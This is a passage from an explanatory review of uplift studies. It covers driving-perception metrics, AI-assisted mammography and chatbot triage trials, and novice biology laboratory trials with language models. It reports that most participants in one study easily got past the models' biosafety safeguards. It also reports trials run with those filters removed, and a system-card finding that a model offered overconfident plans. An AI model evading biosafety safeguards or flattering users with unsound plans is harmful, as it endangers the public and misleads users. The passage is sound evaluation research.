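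Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, which kept an object's history when its label changed, accounted for jaywalking and no longer delayed braking. The simulated car braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Because Uber tested these changes together, we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

### If the planner changes, so does the score

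Planner-centred metrics do not measure the detector alone, because the same errors can score well with one planner and badly with another. In an extreme case, if the planner ignored pedestrians, a detector could miss every pedestrian and still get a perfect PKL.

Li and Yang accept that scores depend on the planner, so they recommend verifying the planner first and comparing scores only if they come from the same planner. Their experiment shows why this dependence is partly useful. They simulated two cars travelling at 14 m/s, one tuned for comfort that needed about 30 m to stop and one tuned for safety that needed about 20 m. For the comfort-tuned car, the worst place to miss a stationary obstacle was 30 m ahead, because it would have hit anything nearer even with perfect detection. The safety-tuned car could have stopped for an obstacle at 25 m, so missing it would have mattered, and a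 metric that gave both cars the same answer would be wrong about at least one of them.

How much the choice matters in practice probably depends on how different the planners are. Pham Cong and colleagues took the image regions that mattered to a planner for straight roads and reused them for a planner that follows curves. Switching to the second planner's own regions improved agreement with that planner's full-resolution decisions by only 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset. But both planners were simple braking controllers, and most frames required no braking.

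One way to avoid the dependence is to calculate how hard any car would have to brake. For a stationary object, the metric of Kaul and colleagues comes down to

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(R - v\,t_r)}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $R$ the distance to the object and $t_r$ the reaction time. At 14 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, an object 50 m ahead requires gentle braking of 2.1 m/s², and one 20 m ahead requires an emergency stop at 6.2 m/s². By measures of this kind, between 65% and 93% of the errors in two driving datasets fell below the researchers' thresholds for concern.

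However, the method doesn't account for where the car is going. In one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical were outside the test car's path, many of them far to the side. Removing those false alarms requires information about lanes and the intended route, which is much of what a planner supplies. Kaul and colleagues recommend their metric for finding errors worth a closer look and say that it cannot replace tests in which the car responds to what it detects.

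It makes sense for a developer with a finished car to test the detector with the planner and tracker that the car will use, and to test again whenever either changes. A company that sells one detector to many carmakers can't do this alone and would have to report a range of scores across planners. The method is even harder to apply where a person replaces the planner, as with object detection in military video, because an analyst who has seen the true scene can't judge the detector's version as if seeing the scene for the first time.

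## Medical triage: cancer screening and chatbot advice

In medicine, a person such as a radiologist or patient usually receives the model's output and decides what to do, as the planner does in the car. Researchers have run randomised trials of a model that sorts mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and of chatbots that advise people on how urgently to seek care. Screening with the mammogram model found more cancers than the process it replaced. The chatbots nearly always named the right illness when researchers tested them alone, but people who used them did no better than people who didn't.

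### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, but breast radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), led from Lund University, tested whether a model could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the model gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The model also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

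The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the control group, with 44% less reading work. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the extra cancers did not come from recalling everyone who looked slightly suspicious.

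But finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved, because some of the extra tumours may grow too slowly to ever harm the woman, and others might have been caught in good time at the next screening. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next round (or within two years of a woman's last screening). They tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers.

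Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning that AI was not much worse, and the researchers had set the limit at 20% more interval cancers. The top of the confidence interval, 18% more, falls just inside that limit.

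Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. The count was lower with AI support, 82 against 93, but the difference could easily be chance. The data are consistent with anything from about 0.6 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to about 0.3 more.

The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and chance is a less likely explanation (p = 0.031). The first figure follows from the rates above:

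$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} = 80.5\%$$

About a third of the gain in sensitivity comes from the 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the rest from the extra 1.4 detected cancers. Any harmless tumours among those extra cancers would also raise sensitivity. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. The extra tumours were mostly small, invasive and absent from the lymph nodes, which the position paper also takes as a sign of real benefit. That's plausible, but showing that fewer women die would take much longer follow-up.

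### Why interval cancers measure the whole pipeline

An interval cancer can result from a failure at any step. The X-ray may not show the tumour, the model may give it a low score and the only radiologist who reads the X-ray may miss it, or the model may flag it and both radiologists may dismiss it. The tumour may also start growing after the screening. Detector accuracy measures only errors in the model's scores.

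A newer version of a model can be better at flagging cancers that radiologists already find without being better at flagging those they miss, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found using data from Norway's screening programme. The newer version of a commercial model gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, which screening had not detected, the figures were 44.5% for the newer version and 45.0% for the older one. A developer who tested only on screen-detected cancers would have seen a clear improvement and not known that it didn't extend to interval cancers.

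Nearly half of those interval cancers got the top score from both versions. Under MASAI's rules, two radiologists would have read those mammograms, but they might still have seen no reason for a recall. Many interval cancers are probably impossible to detect at screening. Radiologists in a Swiss programme re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found no abnormality in 69% of them (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*).

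The interval cancer rate depends on a lot besides the AI, including the time between screenings, the women's ages and how fast tumours grow. Random assignment makes these influences the same on average in both groups, but it does not separate the effects of the model's two functions. MASAI cannot show how much of the gain came from sorting the mammograms, from marking suspicious areas, or from radiologists looking harder once they knew that a score was high. It compared the whole package with Swedish double reading. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, the same package would increase the number of readings instead of reducing it, and its benefit would have to be measured again.

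### Moving urgent scans up the queue

Other radiology software changes only the order in which radiologists read scans. It looks for signs of one urgent condition, such as a stroke, and moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used queueing theory to estimate how much sooner radiologists reach the urgent patients.

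The result depends mainly on traffic intensity, $\rho$, which is the rate at which scans arrive divided by the rate at which radiologists can read them. It is near 0 in an empty clinic and near 1 in an overwhelmed one. In the simplest case, one radiologist reads scans in order of arrival at an average rate $\mu$, and the mean wait is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{\mu(1-\rho)}$$

With the software, the radiologist interrupts other work whenever a flagged scan arrives. Flagged scans therefore wait only for each other, and the remaining scans wait for everything:

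$$W_+ = \frac{\rho_+}{\mu(1-\rho_+)} \qquad W_- = \frac{1}{\mu(1-\rho_+)(1-\rho)} - \frac{1}{\mu}$$

Here $\rho_+$ is the traffic from flagged scans alone. Suppose that a reading takes 10 minutes, 10% of patients have the urgent condition, and $\rho$ is 0.8. The software detects 95% of urgent cases and correctly passes over 89% of the others. It then flags 19.4% of all scans, about half of them false alarms, and the mean waits in minutes are:

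| Patients | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 2 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 49 |
| All with the urgent condition | 40 | 4 |
| Everyone | 40 | 40 |

Patients with the urgent condition wait 36 minutes less on average. The mean wait for all patients stays at 40 minutes because the software doesn't read any scans for the radiologist, so any time saved for one patient is added to the waits of others. The 5% of urgent patients whom the software misses are the worst off, waiting nine minutes longer than they would have without it.

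Thompson and colleagues report a saving of about two minutes in a quiet clinic ($\rho$ = 0.3) and about an hour in a busy one ($\rho$ = 0.8). The hour looks too high, because their summary plot gives 36 minutes for almost the same clinic, and so do the formulas. For the quiet clinic, the formulas give a little over three minutes. On either set of figures, software with the same accuracy saves at least ten times as much time in the busy clinic.

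The condition's prevalence affects the urgent patients less. If 40% of patients have the condition, the time urgent patients save falls only from 36 minutes to 31. But patients whom the software does not flag wait 68 minutes instead of 49, because so many others go ahead of them.

Hospital data fit this pattern. Thompson and other researchers studied more than 11,000 chest scans for blood clots in the lungs at the University of Chicago, as Radiology Business reported in *AI triage software significantly reduces radiology report turnaround times, with a caveat*. After the hospital introduced triage software, the average time to a finished report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during working hours. In the quieter off-hours it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study compared report times before and after the software was introduced, using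 data from 2018 to 2022, so other changes at the hospital may explain some of the drop.

The patients who wait longer may also be urgent cases. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, simulated a queue of brain scans with two triage programs, one to detect a blocked large artery and the other to detect a subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull. Neither program checked for a subarachnoid haemorrhage, another kind of bleed around the brain, which the researchers had ranked as more urgent than the subdural kind. The programs shortened the wait for their target patients but significantly delayed those with subarachnoid haemorrhages.

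These patients did better when the subdural program became less accurate. As its false alarms increased, it moved more of them forward by mistake, until the program was shortening their wait instead of lengthening it. Testing the program only on subdural haemorrhages would show neither effect. Mastrianni and colleagues have no clinical data on several programs working together, so the size of these effects in real hospitals is uncertain.

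### Chatbots alone and with users

When a patient consults a chatbot at home, no radiologist checks the answer. Andrew Bean and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, tested this use in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing someone with symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

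Participants in three of the four arms used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). Those in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
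| Control group | better than people using the models | about the same as people using the models |

The models therefore gave no uplift in choosing care. Uplift was negative for naming conditions, since the control group's odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times those of the participants who used a model. A developer who looked only at the models' 94.9% score for naming conditions would have expected positive uplift. On their own, the models chose the right level of care only a little more than half the time, which partly explains the poor result for care but not the one for naming conditions.

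Information was lost in both directions in these conversations. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the relevant information. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described much the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

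More information was lost between the models' replies and the users' final answers. The models mentioned at least one relevant condition in roughly two-thirds or more of the conversations, but only about a third of users' final answers included one. The models tended to suggest several possibilities, and users had to work out which to believe. These users often failed to act on the correct part of a reply, whereas the duty officer in the evacuation example relied on a model too much. Researchers who study novices using models in biology laboratories have to allow for the same gap between the information a model can provide and what its user manages to do with it.

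Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results did not predict well how people would do. This is inconvenient for developers, because simulated users are much cheaper than a trial with real people.

The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take the answer more seriously. But people don't always follow triage advice in real life either. The 2026 systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* includes a study in which 53% of the patients whom a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours, though some may have recovered or gone elsewhere.

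### Newer chatbots, tested without patients

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms. In 52% of its responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

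The 52% comes from 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 concern just two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes called ketoacidosis. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33. In a supplementary test on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the service made no such errors in 128 responses.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a failure in one of ChatGPT Health's safeguards, a banner with a crisis helpline. For one patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger. This finding concerns the product as OpenAI deployed it, and someone testing the underlying model through a developer interface might never see the banner.

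The format of the test also affected the result for emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the chatbot answer with one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six models newer than Bean's, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the emergency cases in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them and let the models answer in prose, the figure rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with a letter, it was 21%.

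The graders placed the recommendation in the 24-to-48-hour category in every prose error. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, a typical answer recommended checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high. A grader has to reduce this conditional advice to a single letter. A doctor who reviewed a sample also disagreed with the original study's classification of the asthma patient as needing an emergency department.

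The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail real patients. But the replication doesn't show that the service is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested general models rather than ChatGPT Health, and the models generated new answers for each format, so the researchers could not fully separate changes in the advice from changes in its grading. In every format, most of the models' responses also under-triaged the asthma case without measurements.

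Another 2026 test, *CARE-Bench*, covers 11 models and avoids some of these problems. It counts missed care and unnecessary care separately, and it records when an answer includes a question or is ambiguous about what to do.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to let the model ask questions and to supply scripted answers. That would be fairer to the models, since 60% of their prose answers gave advice that depended on something the patient hadn't yet checked or reported. But a script always supplies the right answer, which Bean's participants often failed to do. Neither of the two studies of the 60 cases involved human users, so they don't show whether newer models have closed the gap that Bean and colleagues found. A model that asks better questions might well narrow it, but only another trial with people could show by how much.

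### Comparing the person, the model and both together

Bean and colleagues could compare people alone, models alone and people with models because the scenarios came with correct answers. In real care, the decision often prevents anyone from learning the correct answer. If a nurse sends a patient to hospital and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the hospital prevented serious harm or the patient would have been fine at home. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It is a special case of Holland's point that nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without a treatment.

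Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), including the statistician Kosuke Imai, show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* how much a randomised trial can recover. The trial gives the AI's recommendation to the human decision-maker in some cases, chosen at random, and withholds it in the rest. The human always decides. A decision counts as an error if the person takes no action and the bad outcome follows (a false negative), or acts when the bad outcome would not have happened anyway (a false positive). The risk of a way of deciding is

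$$R = p_{FN} + \ell \, p_{FP}$$

where $p_{FN}$ and $p_{FP}$ are the shares of all cases with each error, and $\ell$ is how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative.

False positives are invisible, so nobody can calculate $R$ for either group. But random assignment means that both groups contain, on average, the same share of people who would stay well without help. If fewer of them appear among the patients sent home, the missing ones must be among those referred to hospital. An invented trial with 1,000 patients in each group shows how this works:

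| | Nurse alone | Nurse with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent home, fell seriously ill | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Sent home, stayed well | 780 | 748 | −32 |
| Referred, would have stayed well at home | unknown | unknown | +32 |
| Referred, would have fallen seriously ill at home | unknown | unknown | +8 |

Per 1,000 patients, the AI prevented 8 false negatives and caused 32 additional false positives. The number of false positives without the AI is unknown, but calculating the difference in risk doesn't require it. That difference is $-8 + 32\ell$, where $\ell$ is the harm of an unnecessary referral relative to that of missing a seriously ill patient. The AI reduces risk if $\ell$ is below 0.25, which means judging a missed patient to be more than four times as bad as an unnecessary referral. This value judgement can't be derived from the data.

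The trial shows less about how the AI would do by itself, because no group of patients had the AI making the decisions. Researchers still know what it recommended in every case. The outcome shows which was right when the AI recommended referring a patient whom the nurse sent home, but not when it recommended sending home a patient whom the nurse referred. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower bounds on the difference in performance between the AI and the human. The bounds are wide if the second kind of disagreement is common.

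The study's data come from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a promise to return or requires cash bail. A scoring system recommended one or the other, and the judge saw its recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The system alone would probably have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble.

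One limit of the method that matters in medicine is that decisions are judged only by what would have happened without action. If a patient would have died at home and also dies in hospital, the referral still counts as correct, though it achieved nothing. A related problem in MASAI is that nobody can know which of the treated cancers would have stayed harmless.

The method also assumes that giving the AI's recommendation in one case does not affect the others, which is false in a radiology queue. If a hospital used triage software on a random half of its scans, flagged patients in that half would move ahead of everyone in the other half. The control patients would wait longer than they would have in a hospital without the software, and their delay would inflate the trial's estimate of the software's benefit. To avoid this, researchers would have to randomise whole shifts or whole hospitals.

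## Laboratory trials: how much AI help adds to a novice's biology work

Patients who consulted chatbots did worse than the chatbots did alone, even though they only had to turn the advice into an answer. A novice in a biology laboratory has to carry out the advice by hand, on living cells that die easily. Biology has become the main field for uplift studies, largely because people fear that language models could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen.

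*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fear centres on skill. Governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, but the equipment and materials for biological work are much more widely available. A novice's lack of skill is therefore one of the main barriers.

Written tests used to offer some reassurance because models did worse on them than experts. Developers lost that way of ruling out danger in early 2025, when OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but it doesn't establish danger, because laboratory work also requires manual skill, the ability to judge whether cells look healthy, the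 right materials, and weeks of trial and error.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of novices in a physical laboratory. Most of the team works at Active Site, an American nonprofit. They recruited 153 people, mainly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practice in the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. All participants first had four hours of training in how to use language models.

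From late June to late August 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day, five days a week. Their five tasks represented building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used only low-risk materials. The researchers called three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) the core sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

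| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79 (0.24–2.62)** |

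The last row shows the trial's main outcome. Only nine people completed the core sequence, five without models and four with them. The interval runs from models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters to models multiplying them by 2.6, so the result is not evidence that models make no difference.

The best evidence of uplift comes from the cell-growing task. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% with the model, 62.5% without, p = 0.025). Model users also succeeded about six days sooner. However, Hong and colleagues tested several tasks and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

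After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any improvement at about 86%.

They also divided four of the tasks into steps and counted how many people reached each one. Model users were ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but these comparisons largely repeat one another, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four. A second analysis avoided this by using only the furthest step each person reached. It put the probability that models helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Models probably helped people start and get further without helping many more of them finish.

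In the recorded conversations, models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often proposed the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, which may explain the results. Model users requested materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct no more often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos can show hand technique. People who used the models more did not grow cells more successfully, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Between the second and eighth weeks, model users lowered their estimates of how much the models helped them, while the internet group increasingly thought that models would have helped.

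### When successes are rare

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence, which called for about 75 people in each group. The usual approximation for the size of each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

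where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates without and with the model. The constants correspond to 90% power and a test that looks only for improvement, at the 5% level. When successes are rare, even a doubling is a small difference in percentage points, and the formula divides by the square of that difference:

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
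|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 37.6% | about 95 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 350 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,500 |

The researchers had recruited for something like the first row and found themselves in the second.

The internet group had five successes, so the model group would have needed 13 for a significant result. Ten successes, twice as many, would have given p = 0.14, and many readers would have concluded that models don't help. Hong and colleagues estimate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The real chances were probably lower, because the exact test they used is stricter than the usual approximation. Yet a doubling could matter a great deal, since it would mean about 66 more successes if 1,000 novices attempted the same work.

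The trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues had much less statistical power. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five of them could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. The three-day task involved getting ordinary laboratory bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin.

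On the first attempt, three of the five ChatGPT users completed the task, compared with one of the five people who didn't use it. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four and three. Chemical analysis confirmed the product for only three of the ChatGPT users and two of the others, so by the strictest measure the groups differed by one person.

With only five participants each, the groups had little chance of producing a significant result. One participant in the internet group succeeded on the first attempt. Four successes in the ChatGPT group would have given p = 0.10, and only success by all five would have brought p below 0.05. After the second attempt, even five successes would not have been enough. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

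Romero-Severson and colleagues called their study a pilot. Based on it, they think uplift studies should replace formal hypothesis tests with detailed records of how people use the AI and where they go wrong. In an early version of the setup, volunteers kept getting instructions from ChatGPT to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Observations like this can help developers decide what to fix or restrict, but they don't measure the size of the uplift, which is needed to estimate marginal risk.

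The pilot is still useful for choosing a task. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because there is little room for uplift if most people succeed without a model. But if the model's effect is modest, too few people in either group will complete such a task for the trial to detect the effect, as probably happened in the larger trial. Their other suggestion avoids this problem by dividing the task into segments and letting everyone attempt each segment even after failing the one before, so that each participant provides several results instead of a single failure.

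### The same models on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in tasks that people did entirely on a computer. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They used eight sets of biology problems, some with time limits of several hours and one with a limit of 13 hours.

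Ten people with no science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program but were new to biology, worked on the coding and design problems. Each typically did one problem, either with or without models.

Accuracy was about 5% for novices without models and just over 17% for those with them, or about three and a half times as high. This is a large effect, and model users did better on seven of the eight problem sets. The headline result, "4.16 times as accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' chance of being right divided by their chance of being wrong.

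On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models also beat the experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, they averaged 0.277, compared with 0.222 for experts and 0.051 for novices without models. But the comparison favors the novices, because they had up to an hour and a half for each question and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes.

On most of the problem sets, the best model alone outscored the novices using models. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the best model alone scored 0.605 and novices with models scored 0.422. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, on which novices with models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so novices probably lost some points by overruling correct answers.

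Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The figure is based on what participants wrote about their work. It includes everyone who gave no sign of difficulty, so it may include some who had difficulty but didn't mention it.

### Why the results differ

The choice of models explains little of the gap between the two larger studies, since both offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Low statistical power doesn't explain all of it either. The laboratory trial was too small to find a modest effect, but if models had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 4.16, about 17 of the 77 people with models would have completed it. Only four did, which makes an effect that large very unlikely.

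The main difference seems to be in what counted as success. A novice can copy a correct answer from the model, and that is enough to succeed at a task on a computer. In the laboratory, they still have to carry out the work, and a mistake at any step can ruin it. The main outcome also required success at three separate tasks, like an AND gate in a fault tree.

However, multiplying the three success rates gives a poor prediction of how many people complete all three tasks. For the internet group, the product is about 1.2%, but 6.6% completed the sequence, presumably because the same capable people tended to succeed at every task. For the model group, the product is about 2.0%. Comparing the two products would suggest that models raised completion by about 60%, but slightly fewer model users than internet users finished. With only nine successes in total, that difference could easily be chance,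 though the product was far too low for both groups.

How much a model helps also depends on what information people have without it. On one virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave all the human participants the scientific paper that described the underlying method. Those without models scored 0.582 and those with models scored 0.534, not a significant difference. This result needs some caution because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the question. But it suggests that much of the models' help on other problems came from finding information. In the laboratory trial, the internet group had eight weeks to find the same information themselves.

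It is harder to say how much users' skill with AI contributed. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had tested language models before, whereas the laboratory participants mostly relied on their four hours of training. More practised users might have got more useful help from the models in the laboratory. Heavy use was not clearly linked to success, but this is only weak evidence against that possibility, because people who are struggling may also ask for help more often.

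### From uplift to risk

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the laboratory results before they were known. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who have mastered a technique forget how hard it is to learn.

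The forecasters also estimated the probability that in 2028 people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them did not change their answer.

Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. The median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore judged that a fivefold increase in the success rate would roughly double the risk. That is plausible, because an outbreak has many other possible causes and an attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and they never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one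 project. However, the forecasters were judging a very rare event, and nobody can check their estimate against data.

### What developers have tested since

Much of the evidence on 2026 models comes from system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and safeguards, and concerns written plans. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. In one, participants wrote virology protocols. According to *Section 2*, a summary of that part of the card, protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Differences of about one failure may be noise, since the newer Opus model did worse than the older one, and this makes the apparent improvement with Mythos Preview less certain.

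Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, relies more on expert judgement. Biology experts worked with a version of the model that had its safeguards removed, then rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills knowledge gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model the same or lower.

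In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates each spent 16 hours working with a specialist in language models on a plan to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell the experts' plans from the others, and the best plan by a non-expert outscored one of the experts' plans on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

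These are useful findings about what the model can do, but they do not measure uplift as an uplift trial does, because no team worked without the model. The only baseline is what participants believed they could have done alone. Hong and colleagues' participants considerably changed their minds about how much models helped, which is a reason not to rely on such beliefs.

The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 tended to present optimistic plans and revise them readily when someone objected. Users who did not know how to challenge it carried forward errors that other users were more likely to catch. This may help explain why novices gain less than test scores suggest.

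Manual skill may be becoming less of a barrier. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a laboratory's robot and instruments, though people designed the experiments and did the bench work. If robots can do more of the manual work, a trial that tests only what novices do by hand will miss part of what a model can add.

### Do trial results expire?

Developers had already replaced the models that Hong and colleagues tested by the time the study was published in February 2026. One of the trial's organisers, in an account published by METR, counted four new frontier models launched while it was running. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, too short for an eight-week trial. Preparing this trial took four people more than a year.

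The organiser proposes using trials to calibrate cheaper tests. Researchers would run a laboratory trial about every six months and give the same models the usual written tests. The comparison would show how much laboratory success goes with a given score, and developers could use the scores to judge new models until the next trial. Funding such a trial is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run it well. The trial already run cost $1.9 million, while the organiser puts LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million.

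This is a good reply to the objection, but one trial links only one generation of models to one very uncertain result. At least one more trial is needed to see how success in the laboratory changes as test scores rise. Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' 0.221 (*Section 2*). The 2025 trial doesn't show what a score that high means for a novice's chances in the laboratory. The forecasters expected little change, with a median prediction that 7% of model users would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. However, Parry and colleagues note that models' test scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

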